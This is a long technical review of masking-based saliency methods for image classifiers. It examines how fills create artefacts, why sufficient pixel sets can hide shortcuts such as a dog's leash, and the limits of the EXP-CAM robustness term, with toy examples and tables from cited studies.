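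The inpainting algorithm used only the remaining pixels, so these must still have contained the evidence the classifiers needed. The pattern of holes had disrupted the classifiers without removing that evidence. The experiment also shows that one artefact can disrupt many networks at once, so a mask that works on several classifiers does not necessarily cover real evidence.

Żołna and colleagues avoided the problem by continuing to train the classifier on masked images, and by training the masking network against a changing collection of earlier versions of that classifier. The total variation of the masks fell from 7,000 to 2,500, and inpainting no longer restored the label. These masks may be useful for finding objects, but they don't explain the decision of one frozen classifier. If every image in a dataset consisted of two identical halves, and a classifier used only the left half, the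 new method would still mark both halves, because another classifier could use the right one.

### Fills that resemble photographs

Another approach is to make the filled image look real. Chang and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to complete photographs with missing parts. Their method, FIDO, also changes the search by learning a probability of keeping each pixel and drawing new random masks at every step, so the search cannot rely on the details of any single mask.

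They compared the GAN with five other fills: the average colour of the training data, blur, random colour with noise, the average of nearby pixels, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), another type of network that can complete images. To estimate artefacts, they measured the share of each mask that lay outside a hand-drawn box around the object, using 1,971 ImageNet images. The GAN had the lowest share.

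They also used a test by Dabkowski and Gal that needs no fill. It cuts out the smallest rectangle containing the whole mask, enlarges it and runs the classifier on the result. The Saliency Metric is

log(max(a, 0.05)) − log p

where a is the rectangle's share of the image and p is the probability of the class on the enlarged crop. Lower is better. Masks made with the average colour scored 0.836, those made with blur 0.766, and those made with the GAN −0.021. Because the rectangle includes every pixel inside it, even those the mask left out, the metric tests the region more than the mask itself.

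The GAN was only partly responsible for the improvement. In a separate test on 1,000 images, Chang and colleagues combined the GAN with the older search of Fong and Vedaldi, and the best version of this combination scored 0.535. FIDO scored 0.763 with blur and −0.092 with the GAN. Without smoothing, even the GAN left small artefacts outside the objects.

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, found much less benefit. They trained masking networks with several fills and measured localisation error, the percentage of images in which a box around the mask does not match the box around the object.

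| Fill | Frozen classifier | Classifier retrained on masked images |
|---|---|---|
| None (removed pixels set to zero) | 36.1% | 33.2% |
| Blur | 36.2% | 34.2% |
| The GAN used by Chang and colleagues | 39.4% | 33.6% |
| DFNet, another image-completion network | 39.6% | 38.7% |

With a frozen classifier, both image-completion networks made localisation worse by more than three percentage points. On the Saliency Metric, DFNet scored −0.03, blur 0.08 and the GAN 0.11. The GAN, which did best for Chang and colleagues, therefore did worst of these three fills for Phang and colleagues. This is probably because Phang and colleagues trained one masking network on many images, with a smoothness penalty, and had already prevented many of the artefacts that a better fill would remove. EXP-CAM optimises each image separately, so it might benefit more from a better fill.

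Realistic fills can also restore evidence that the mask removed. Suppose a mask in the toy example keeps only the leash, which scores 2 on noise and fails. A network that has learned to complete photographs may draw a dog at the end of the leash. If it does, the score rises to 4 and the leash appears sufficient when it is not.

This is a particular concern with Double-sided Remove and Reconstruct (DoRaR), the method of Qin and colleagues. DoRaR selects a few small blocks of pixels and fills the rest with values drawn at random from training images. A generator then turns this into a complete image, which the frozen classifier labels. A second generator does the same with the unselected blocks, and training favours selections that leave this second image hard to classify. But the first generator is trained to produce images that the classifier labels correctly, so it may learn to add evidence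 missing from the selected blocks.

On MNIST digits, four of the 49 blocks gave an accuracy of 81.3%, compared with 18.1% for blocks chosen by plain gradients. On CIFAR-10 photographs, four of the 64 blocks gave 36.3%, and the other 60 gave only 49.1%, although the classifier was correct on 95% of the original images. The generator evidently lost a lot of information even when it had almost the whole image.

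Qin and colleagues also built a dataset by altering a short stretch of recorded mouse movements. It was the only dataset on which they could check the explanations directly, because they knew which features should be selected. Of the features that DoRaR selected, 76.5% fell in the altered stretch. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input and has no special protection against artefacts, did slightly better at 79.2%, though it took far longer to run.

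### Switching off activations

Activation-Deactivation, the method of Chanchal and colleagues, tries to avoid having to choose a fill. A convolutional network computes each activation from a small window of the layer below. The method passes the mask through the network along with the image, and sets an activation to zero if the fraction of its window that the mask keeps is at or below a threshold τ. It repeats this through the network so that removed regions don't influence later layers.

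A window on the border of the mask contains both kept and removed pixels, and the method cannot separate their effects. Chanchal and colleagues call this a leak. A higher threshold τ reduces leaks but also discards some of the kept evidence. They set τ to 0 in their experiments, which switches off only activations whose windows lie entirely in the removed area. Scattered masks are the worst case because nearly every window contains both kinds of pixel.

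Chanchal and colleagues prove that the modified network gives the same output as the original when there is no mask, but the proof doesn't cover masked images, which are the ones that matter here. Later layers still process zeros as values. Networks commonly process zeros around the edges of an image, but not in an irregularly shaped hole in the middle, so the shape of the mask may still affect the result.

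The experiments used three networks and 150 images from each of four datasets. In one photograph of an ibex, ordinary fills produced explanations made of small background patches and almost none of the animal, while the new method selected its head and horns. When the researchers pasted the explanations onto plain colours, the network generally kept its label more often with the new method's explanations than with those from ordinary fills, and they report improvements of up to 62.5%. No ordinary fill was consistently best. For one network, the darkest and lightest fills gave similar results on ImageNet, but the average colour worked best on another dataset.

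Some of the improvement may come from the new explanations being larger. In the strictest setting, they were between 2% and 20% larger than those from the best ordinary fill, and a larger piece of the original image is more likely to preserve its label. The test also relies on plain coloured fills, so it measures how robust an explanation is to those fills, not whether the explanation is free of artefacts.

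### From grey to blur

Tests of SEAMS, the method of Trędowicz and colleagues, show how much a result can depend on the fill. During the search, SEAMS uses a fill that combines the distorted copy of the image with a blurred copy. Trędowicz and colleagues then tested the finished masks with two simpler fills, grey and blur. The table gives the probability of the original class.

| Image | Grey fill | Blurred fill |
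|---|---|---|
| Average of ten images | 0.682 | 0.934 |
| Spaniel | 0.341 | 0.932 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.261 | 1.000 |
| Carousel | 0.967 | 0.968 |

The masks kept less than 2% of the pixels on average. Those pixels were enough for the classifier to recognise the carousel with either fill. It identified the coucal with certainty when the fill was blurred, but not when it was grey. Trędowicz and colleagues interpret this gap as a measure of how much a mask relies on the coarse shapes and colours that blur preserves. That probably explains part of the gap, but grey also adds sharp edges around the kept pixels, which could lower the score by themselves. Comparing two fills can't separate the effect of losing context from the effect of adding an artefact.

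Another of their experiments shows that a high class probability can come mostly from the fill. They kept 10% of the pixels in each of 100 images and filled in the rest by interpolating between them and adding a little noise. SEAMS masks gave an average class probability of 58.8%. Pixels scattered at random gave 51.6%, and those chosen by Integrated Gradients, a standard saliency method, gave 28.3%. Random pixels gave a high probability because they were spread evenly, so the interpolation could rebuild much of the photograph. A compact box in the centre with the same number of pixels gave only 13.5%.

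The SEAMS masks also worked on a different type of network, where the average probability was 53.6%, compared with 43.9% for random pixels. This suggests that the masks don't depend only on the quirks of one classifier, although the artefacts that Żołna and colleagues found also carried over to other networks.

### Why more noise is not enough

Changing the fill at every step prevents a search from relying on chance features of one fill. If one sample of noise happens to contain a shape that raises the score, the next will not. But this only helps with features that differ between samples.

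Samples of Gaussian noise differ in every pixel but share the same fine grain, and networks are sensitive to texture. The border between the photograph and the noise also stays in the same place across samples, because the mask determines it. A search that can no longer benefit from a contour against black may therefore find one that works against noise. Chang and colleagues saw the type of artefact change in this way. With blur, the older search produced small isolated patches, and with random colour and noise, it produced lines away from the object.

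EXP-CAM tests each mask on black as well as noise, so an outline that resembles something only against black will do badly on the robustness term. This benefit is perhaps a better argument for the term than the one about background cues, but it is limited, since the swirls on the cup appeared even with three types of fill.

Varying the fill therefore reduces masking artefacts but does not remove them. Using different kinds of fill, such as blur, plain colours and real scenes, should help more than adding more noise samples. Restricting the mask is at least as important, because this acts on the outline, which no change of fill affects. A simple check is to smooth the edges of a finished mask, shift it by a few pixels, and test it with a fill that the search never used. The mask will probably fail if it depends on a fine pattern, but should usually survive if it covers real evidence.

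### Why a box around the object is a poor test

Many of these comparisons judge a mask by whether it falls inside a box around the object. This assumes anything outside the box is an error. If the classifier uses the background, a faithful mask has to include some of it, and will score worse than a mask that leaves the background out.

Chang and colleagues' results show how confusing this can be. The control in the last row of the table is a fixed box in the centre that covers half of every image.

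| Fill used to make the mask | Localisation error | Saliency Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colour and noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| No mask, fixed central box | 46.9% | 0.414 |

The GAN produced the masks with the smallest share outside the object's box, but it had the worst localisation error. The two measures differ because localisation counts as correct only if the overlap between the mask's box and the object's box is more than half of the area they cover together. A mask that shows only a dog's face lies entirely inside the dog's box but fails if its own box covers less than half of the dog's box.

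The central box uses no information about the image or the classifier, yet it scored better than five of the six fills on both measures. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a method can score well by marking the centre of every picture.

A box also doesn't show whether a highlighted background region is an artefact or a real cue. One of Chang and colleagues' masks for a tench, a freshwater fish, included part of the net around it, which they suggest the classifier was using as context. When Qin and colleagues allowed only a few blocks of pixels for photographs of ships, their method often selected sky and water. These pixels may well have been informative, although the generator could have drawn the ship when it filled in the rest of the image.

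A better way to test whether a background feature matters is to alter it directly in the original photograph. Fong and Vedaldi did this when one of their masks for "chocolate sauce" highlighted a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. They blurred a plain rectangle around each object in turn, a change too simple to contain a finely tuned pattern. Blurring the spoon lowered the chocolate sauce score more than blurring the jar did. When they looked through ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce, spoons seemed more common than jars.

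## Why a mask can keep a shortcut and still pass

Blurring the spoon in the chocolate sauce photograph was informative because it changed pixels that the mask had highlighted. EXP-CAM's robustness term puts noise only outside the mask, so a shortcut inside the mask stays unchanged.

### A short proof

In the term's composite image, m⊙x + (1 − m)⊙r, every pixel in the mask has m = 1. The noise r is multiplied by 0 at those pixels, so they keep their original values whatever noise is drawn.

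Now let C be the pixels of a shortcut, such as a watermark, and let Z be the range of allowed fills. Suppose the watermark is enough to produce the original label whatever fill surrounds it:

for every z in Z: arg max f(x_C; z) = arg max f(x)

This is the definition of a sufficient set, with C in place of S. A mask that shows only the watermark is therefore sufficient and passes for every fill in Z. If the watermark determines the label in every possible image, the mask passes even the unrestricted condition.

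The proof holds whatever C depicts, whether a watermark, a patch of lawn or a dog's face. The watermark mask would also pass if the classifier gave this label to every image. Telling that classifier apart from one that relies on the watermark requires an image without the watermark, and the term never produces one while the watermark is in the mask.

A mask that passes on noise or a limited range of fills may fail when more of the original image is visible, so the cue it keeps may not control the label in a real scene. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) describe a photograph of a ladybug in which a small set of pixels on a plain fill was enough for the label "ladybug". When they restored at most 20 more pixels from the photograph, the label changed to "eft", a young newt, although the complete photograph was again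 labelled "ladybug".

### The same dog, framed twice

The toy classifier shows how a search for a small mask can return one that contains only shortcuts. It still adds 2 points for the dog, 2 for the leash and 1 for the grass, with a threshold of 3. Suppose that in a wide shot the dog covers 20% of the image, the leash 3% and the grass 40%. In a close-up, the dog covers 60%, the leash 3% and the grass 20%.

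| What the mask keeps | Score under noise | Area in the wide shot | Area in the close-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 20% | 60% |
| Leash | 2 | 3% | 3% |
| Dog and leash | 4 | 23% | 63% |
| Dog and grass | 3 | 60% | 80% |
| Leash and grass | 3 | 43% | 23% |
| All three | 5 | 63% | 83% |

In the wide shot, the smallest mask that passes is the dog with its leash, at 23%. In the close-up, it is the leash with the grass, also at 23%, so the explanation for "dog" leaves out the dog. Only the framing differs between the two cases; the classifier and its score of 5 for the full photograph are the same.

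Even if the label must survive every possible fill, the mask can leave out the dog. A cat in the complement could change the label, so suppose the mask also keeps the space where a cat could appear, which is the remaining 17% of the close-up. The complement is then only the dog's region, and its fill can add 0 to 2 points. The score lies between 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 and 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, so every possible fill gives "dog". This mask covers 40% of the image, whereas the smallest mask that includes the dog and withstands every fill covers 80%.

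EXP-CAM uses robustness as a weighted penalty rather than a pass mark, but changing the weights would not solve the problem. The dog alone and the leash alone both score 2, so they receive the same robustness penalty. The leash is smaller, so its total penalty including area is always lower, and no choice of these two weights can produce a mask of the dog alone. Raising the robustness weight may add the dog to the close-up's mask, since a higher score means more confidence, but the leash stays. A high enough weight also adds the grass.

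Requiring the mask to be necessary as well as sufficient doesn't rule out the shortcut either. Kelly and Chockler test necessity by removing the mask's pixels and keeping the rest of the image. If the label changes, the removed pixels were necessary. In the close-up, removing the leash and grass leaves only the dog, which scores 2 and is labelled "not dog", so the mask with no dog in it passes this test too. The abstract of *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* lists necessity among the method's aims, but none of the penalties in the method's loss is computed on the image with the mask's pixels removed.

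### What the other penalties reward

EXP-CAM's loss is also more likely to keep a shortcut because the label y comes from the classifier, not from a person, so the loss preserves wrong labels as well as right ones. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) includes a photograph of a lemon that a network classified as a golf ball, apparently because of the grass behind it. A mask showing only the lemon would probably lower the probability of "golf ball" and so receive a large penalty. Keeping the grass would reduce that penalty.

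Activation matching can also keep a shortcut in the mask, because some of the activations the explanation has to reproduce come from the background. If we treat the toy classifier's four detectors as its activations, the original image gives (1, 1, 1, 0) for dog, leash, grass and cat. A mask of the dog and leash gives (1, 1, 0, 0), and a mask of the leash and grass gives (0, 1, 1, 0). Both have a squared difference of 1 from the original, so activation matching penalizes omitting the grass as much as omitting the dog, even in the wide shot, where the label doesn't need the grass.

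Real networks have many more activations, but Suhail and colleagues saw a similar effect. When they used only the losses for matching activations and outputs, the mask grew to cover nearly the whole image.

The area penalty works in the opposite direction, but it depends only on a region's size, so it is good at removing a large lawn but not a leash, a watermark or a metal token in the corner of an X-ray. The penalties on the label's probability can also remove some background, especially if it contains evidence for another class. This may be why many of EXP-CAM's masks look clean. For a photograph of an aircraft carrier, the mask left out the waves, and confidence rose from 0.76 to 0.81.

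### Shortcuts in EXP-CAM's own examples

Several of the masks that Suhail and colleagues publish contain background or other doubtful evidence.

| Photograph | Classifier's label | What the mask keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a leash | Dog | The dog and the leash |
| Basketball hoop | Basketball | Only the ring |
| Bird in front of a window shade | Window shade | The shade, without the bird |
| Wooden toilet seat | Paint brush | Mostly the decorative print on the seat |
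| Stinkhorn mushroom | Goldfish | The mushroom and parts of the background |
| Charger | Radio | The charger |

The basketball example is the most relevant to the claim about background cues because the mask kept only the hoop's ring. ImageNet's category refers to the ball, and hoops often appear with basketballs. The classifier's confidence in "basketball" was 0.90 with the mask and 0.89 for the full photograph. The robustness weight for this image was 45, the highest that Suhail and colleagues list in *EXP-CAM*. A high weight therefore doesn't prevent such masks, though one image can't show that it causes them.

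The toilet seat shows a different limitation. Its misleading print is part of the object, so even a perfect method of perturbing the background would leave the print in place. In the charger example, the mask excluded the background and isolated the object, but confidence in the wrong label rose from 0.28 to 0.91. Suhail and colleagues present this as a better explanation than an attention map, which highlighted the adapter box. It may be, but someone who took confidence as a sign of a sound decision would trust the classifier more after seeing the explanation, even though the classifier was wrong.

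Suhail and colleagues interpret the leash as a shortcut the classifier learned, and they explain the paint brush and goldfish errors the same way.

### The missing ablation

An ablation removes one component of a method to find out what that component contributes. To test the claim, one would explain the same images with and without the robustness term, then count how many masks in each case contain a known shortcut, which could be a watermark that the classifier had learned to use. The masks would need to be the same size, because a smaller mask may exclude the watermark just by keeping fewer pixels.

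The ablation in *EXP-CAM* does not do this. It describes what happens with activation and output matching alone, then discusses the area and total variation penalties. Heavy weights on these penalties gave a compact mask, and lighter weights gave a broader one. The earlier *Activation Matching* article varies the same two penalties and reports that relaxing them brought in more of the dog and some of the background. This suggests that the area penalty keeps out much of the background.

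With activation and output matching alone, Suhail and colleagues' mask covered nearly the entire image. When they left out only the area penalty, it covered the dog and resembled an outline of the object. A penalty other than the area penalty may therefore have removed the background. Total variation is not an obvious candidate, since a mask covering the whole image has no internal edges to penalise. The robustness term could be responsible, but so could the binarisation penalty or the way the training proceeded.

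*Med-CAM* doesn't settle the question either, because it has no ablation or planted shortcut. On breast tissue slides, Suhail and colleagues gave activation matching, minimality and robustness relative weights of 10, 100 and 10, and average confidence rose from 85% on the original images to 96% on the explanations. On photographs of skin lesions, the weights were 10, 150 and 20, and average confidence rose from 75% to 93%.

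The objective directly rewards confidence, so these increases are weak evidence that the masks contain medically relevant features. The skin classifier was wrong on 15% of its test images. For those images, the same procedure would favor masks that preserve the wrong diagnosis, and could make the classifier more confident in it, as happened with the charger. Many of the skin masks closely follow the edge of the lesion, which is encouraging, but the classifier could still be using the surrounding skin as well.

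### Five per cent of a photograph

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that pixels sufficient for a classifier's prediction can be meaningless to people. The paper uses "overinterpretation" to mean that a classifier is confident about an image region containing nothing a person would recognise as evidence for the label.

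Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, whose photographs have only 1,024 pixels. Starting from a complete image, they removed one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced the classifier's confidence least. They kept the last 5%, about 51 pixels, as the selected subset and replaced all the others with the dataset's average colour. ImageNet photographs have too many pixels for this procedure, so there they used gradients to remove 100 pixels at a time and kept the last 10%.

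The table gives accuracy on the test images. The last two columns are for new networks that Carter and colleagues trained using only the selected pixels, or only pixels chosen at random.

| Network and dataset | Full images | Selected pixels | New network, selected pixels | New network, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
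| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2% | 73.9% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 45.1% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the original networks were about as accurate on 5% of the pixels as on the full photographs, and slightly more confident, by 0.012 to 0.035 on average. Four people classified 100 of these subsets and were correct 19.2% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. They needed half of the pixels to reach 68.2%. A network trained to resist small adversarial changes also made confident decisions from subsets that looked meaningless.

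On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of only 9.1% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay near the edges of the photograph. They showed the outline of the plate and the table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and were in the sky for a traffic light. EXP-CAM's robustness term is supposed to discourage background cues like these, yet they were sufficient for the classifier when the rest of the image was a flat colour.

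### How much the retrained networks prove

Carter and colleagues retrained the networks to test whether the selected pixels were a quirk of one classifier or a real pattern in the dataset. They conclude that the pixels contain valid statistical signals, because new networks could learn from them and classify new images. That is plausible, but the results could also have a less interesting explanation.

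The original classifier helped choose the pixels by favouring those that supported its predicted label, so their positions and colours may reveal that label. A new network could learn to predict the label from them without finding any pattern that existed in the photographs before the selection.

Results from pairs of different networks support this. A ResNet20 trained on pixels that a ResNet18 had selected reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 92.5% when trained on full photographs. A ResNet18 trained on a ResNet20's selection reached 92.5%, well below its usual 95.2%. In both cases, the new network was about as accurate as the one that had selected the pixels. The ResNet18's selection probably passed on some of its answer, because it is otherwise hard to see why a ResNet20 would do better with 5% of a photograph than with all of it.

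Networks trained on ordinary photographs classified these subsets much less accurately. One ResNet18 was correct on 94.8% of its own subsets, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, was correct on only 25.8% of them. The subsets were therefore quite specific to the classifier that produced them.

We should read the ImageNet results with similar caution. Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy when trained on selected pixels and 64.5% when trained on random ones, so most of its accuracy did not depend on the selection. When a prediction counted as correct if the right label was among the top five, random pixels did slightly better, at 85.4% compared with 83.7%. Photographs contain a lot of repeated information, so a scattered 10% of the pixels can still show the rough shape of the object.

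The location of the selected pixels also depends on the search. With ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, they gathered along the bottom edge, mainly because of how the search broke ties. When Carter and colleagues broke ties at random, the pixels moved towards the centre. The gradient-based search, which they used for ImageNet, also tended to select pixels near the edges on CIFAR-10. So it isn't clear how much of the concentration near ImageNet's borders is due to the classifier and how much to the search.

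Carter and colleagues ran the classifier on every sufficient subset, so those pixels were enough for a confident prediction with the one fill they used. But some of the subsets would probably fail under EXP-CAM's noise, and its total variation penalty would also discourage such scattered pixels. A leash or a watermark is compact, so the noise and the penalty would be less likely to exclude it.

### Newer networks and a different search

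Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, measured sufficient sets for 15 ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 photographs. Their search divides the image into four large blocks and tests which combinations preserve the label. It then splits the useful blocks into smaller ones and ranks the pixels by their influence. It adds pixels to a plain fill in that order until the classifier gives the original label again.

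The average set covered between 5% and 25% of the image, depending on the network. Larger networks tended to need less. EVA Giant, with about a billion parameters, needed 5.4%. Very small sufficient sets are therefore a weakness of newer networks as well as the older ones that Carter and colleagues studied.

The two studies describe the sets differently. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier tests in which sets from their search almost always lay inside the object's outline or overlapped it, whereas Carter and colleagues found many pixels near the edges of the photograph. Kelly and colleagues' sets for Inception v3 were also much larger, at 23.9% of the image compared with 9.1%, even though they only had to keep the same label, not reach 90% confidence. The two studies used different images, but the sets are probably also larger because the search works with blocks and is less able to find scattered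 pixels. A method that finds compact regions on the object may miss smaller sets elsewhere.

Their findings on misclassified images also conflict. Carter and colleagues found that correctly classified images had larger sufficient sets than misclassified ones on CIFAR-10. Kelly and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where the sets for misclassified images were larger by about 2.6% of the image area. Mask size therefore doesn't reliably show whether a decision depends on a shortcut.

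Chanchal and colleagues give another reason to be careful with masks that contain only background. Using ordinary fills, they found sufficient sets for a platypus that included no part of the animal, as with their ibex. The background may have been a real cue, but the fill may also have helped make it sufficient.

### Masks for labels the classifier rejected

A sufficient set does not have to be the evidence behind the original decision. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* shows this with four random ImageNet photographs and five random labels, including "gibbon", "shovel" and "black widow". For every combination, a search like that of Carter and colleagues found a subset of the photograph's pixels that the network assigned to the random label with more than 90% confidence. The network had not given those labels to the full photographs, so the subsets can't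 explain its original decisions.

In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) turn this problem into a test using two terms from logic. A saliency method is complete if it can justify the label the classifier gives, and sound if it cannot justify labels the classifier rejects. Checking that a mask preserves the label tests only completeness.

To measure completeness and soundness, Gupta and colleagues restore an image's pixels to a grey background in order of importance and average the probability of a label along the way. Call this average g, and let f be the label's probability on the full image. Completeness requires g to be at least αf, and soundness requires it to be at most f/β, where α and β should be as close to 1 as possible. For one CIFAR-10 image of a bird, the network gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001, but they produced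 a mask for "frog" with an average probability of 0.71, even with a penalty on total variation. The mask for the correct label averaged about 0.90, so the method was nearly complete for this image but far from sound.

EXP-CAM could use the same control. After finding a mask for "dog", one would train another autoencoder on the same photograph with "cat" as the target label. If the "cat" mask also passed the noise test with high confidence, passing would be poor evidence that the "dog" mask showed why the classifier answered "dog". Gupta and colleagues found that total variation penalties and coarser masks improve soundness, so EXP-CAM may do better than a search over individual pixels, but this would need testing.

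### When showing the shortcut is the right answer

A good defence of the shortcuts in EXP-CAM's masks is that if a classifier uses a leash to recognise dogs, a faithful explanation should include the leash. Carter and colleagues make this argument for their own meaningless-looking subsets, and warn that methods biased towards what people expect may hide a classifier's faults. On this view, a robustness term that removed the leash would make the explanation worse.

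The reply supports one version of the claim about background cues. Noise exposes a mask that leaves out evidence the label needs, so the term discourages explanations that depend on background they do not show, at least for the fills it tests. This is useful, but an explanation can still contain shortcuts, as the leash example shows, and the term cannot affect whether the classifier has learned them.

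Even this version holds only if the classifier used the pixels in the mask. The masks for "gibbon" and "frog" show that a search can find sufficient pixels that played no part in the original decision. Before treating a leash in a mask as proof of a shortcut, one should alter the leash in the original photograph, as with the spoon, and check whether the score falls.

People who rely on an explanation also have to be able to understand it. A radiologist who sees a mask around a metal token can recognise that the token is not a sign of pneumonia. The 51 scattered pixels from a CIFAR-10 photograph may be just as faithful, but people could rarely tell what they showed, so they would be unlikely to recognise a shortcut among them.

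## Why a mask on the object does not show that the background is unused

A mask that covers only the dog does not show that the classifier ignores the background, although many readers would draw that conclusion. A prediction can have several sufficient sets, and the method of Suhail and colleagues shows only one mask per image. A mask that includes a leash at least lets readers see that the classifier may depend on the leash.

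### Two routes to the same label

Suppose that the dog's weight in the toy classifier rises from 2 to 3, while everything else stays the same:

score = 3·dog + 2·leash + 1·grass − 3·cat

The threshold for "dog" is still 3. The table uses the wide shot, with noise in place of whatever the mask leaves out.

| What stays visible | Score | Label | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, leash and grass | 6 | Dog | 63% |
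| Dog | 3 | Dog | 20% |
| Leash and grass | 3 | Dog | 43% |
| Leash | 2 | Not dog | 3% |
| Grass | 1 | Not dog | 40% |

The dog alone is now sufficient, and so are the leash and grass together. A search for the smallest mask that passes returns the dog. (With a light area penalty, EXP-CAM might add the leash to raise the confidence.) But half of the photograph's 6 points come from the background, and the same classifier would label a picture of a leash on a lawn "dog".

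In the close-up, the same search would still return the leash and grass, so the photograph's framing determines which of the two routes the reader sees.

Passing the noise test proves only that the classifier doesn't need the background when the whole dog is visible. If a fence hides half of the dog, the dog contributes only 1.5 points, which is too few to produce the label. The leash and grass raise the score to 4.5, which is enough, so the label then depends on them.

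Real classifiers can often reach the same answer from more than one part of an image. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) describes a search for several sufficient sets in one image. The search divides the image into coarse patches, discards those that a saliency map ranks low, and builds up combinations of the rest, keeping a fixed number of promising ones at each step. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a search of this kind on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using a 7 by 7 grid of patches and counting a set as sufficient if it preserved at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient set covering no more than a fifth of the image, and about 30% had more than one such set, with any two sharing at most one patch. These figures don't show how often one of the sets lay in the background, since both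 could be on the object, such as a dog's face and its hind legs.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) includes real counterparts to the leash on the lawn, such as photographs of bird feeders with no bird in them that four ImageNet classifiers all label "hummingbird". The researchers ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages by how strongly each one activated a feature that the classifier had learned. They then searched the top 625 for images that all four networks misclassified, and built a dataset covering 100 classes. Because they selected the photographs for this error, the dataset cannot be used to estimate how often a feeder alone is enough to produce the label. Training on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes reduced the problem, but "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected.

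### Sufficient and necessary evidence

Whether the label would change without a sufficient set is a separate question. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, set out the formal version. A set S is contrastive if changing it can change the label while the rest of the image, R, stays as it was:

for some z: arg max f(x_R; z) ≠ arg max f(x)

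With noise as the fill, the dog in the toy image does not meet this condition. Removing the dog leaves 3 points, which is enough to keep the label, so the dog is not necessary. Removing the leash and grass also leaves 3 points, so the dog is sufficient on its own. Changing the label requires removing the dog and either the leash, which leaves 1 point, or the grass, which leaves 2.

Every contrastive set shares at least one feature with every sufficient set, because any sufficient set left intact would preserve the label. A complete list of one kind of set therefore determines the other, and Canizales and colleagues use this in one of their search algorithms.

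A complete list of minimal sufficient sets would show whether the background helps preserve the label for a given photograph and range of fills. If one of the sets lies entirely in the background, the background alone can produce the label. If none of them contains any background, the background does not help preserve the label.

The search is long because even a grid of 49 patches has 2⁴⁹ combinations, or about 563 trillion. Canizales and colleagues shorten it by using concepts such as "harbour" and "forest" instead of pixels. They represent each concept as a direction in the network's internal activations, erase some of the concepts, and check whether the label changes. For some correctly classified ships, "harbour" alone was sufficient, and for some deer, "forest" was. For one network's correctly classified cars, their most productive search found an average of 548 minimal sufficient sets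 of concepts per image with one erasure method and 92 with another.

Those numbers depend heavily on the method, and the "harbour" result is weaker than it looks. Canizales and colleagues derive their concepts from CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and captions about harbours probably resemble captions about ships. The "harbour" direction may therefore partly represent ships. Their quick check also assumes that restoring a concept never turns the classifier away from its original label, an assumption that can fail if the concept is evidence for another class.

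Removing the object is a much easier test to run. If the label stays the same, the background is sufficient to produce it, as in the toy image. If the label changes, we learn less, because the background may still determine the label in close cases such as the dog behind the fence. The test requires the outline of the whole object. Removing only the pixels in EXP-CAM's mask is not enough, since a mask of the dog's face leaves its body in the picture.

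### Classifiers with planted shortcuts

Researchers can check what an explanation misses by building the shortcut into the classifier themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* to test whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the user does not suspect. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to all training images of one class. Their tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, assessing knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds.

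They then confirmed that the shortcut worked by adding the tag to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the class with the planted tag. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it switched less than 10% of the time.

The table shows results for the tag on hand X-rays. Each number is the similarity between two saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

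| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut model against clean model, on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Clean model on tagged images, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when it was present and the model relied on it. But they also highlighted it for clean models, with scores not much lower, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

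The middle row matters most because a saliency map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image, even if adding the tag would change the model's answer. The same must be true of optimised masks, although Adebayo and colleagues did not test any. If a model relies on hospital tags, its mask for an untagged X-ray may still cover only the bones.

For three of the methods, the similarity in that row is fairly low, so the planted shortcut did change the maps in some way. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful about such differences and argues that some explanations may help to detect unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut. That is a reasonable way to evaluate explanation methods, but someone checking a hospital's classifier rarely has a shortcut-free version to compare it with.

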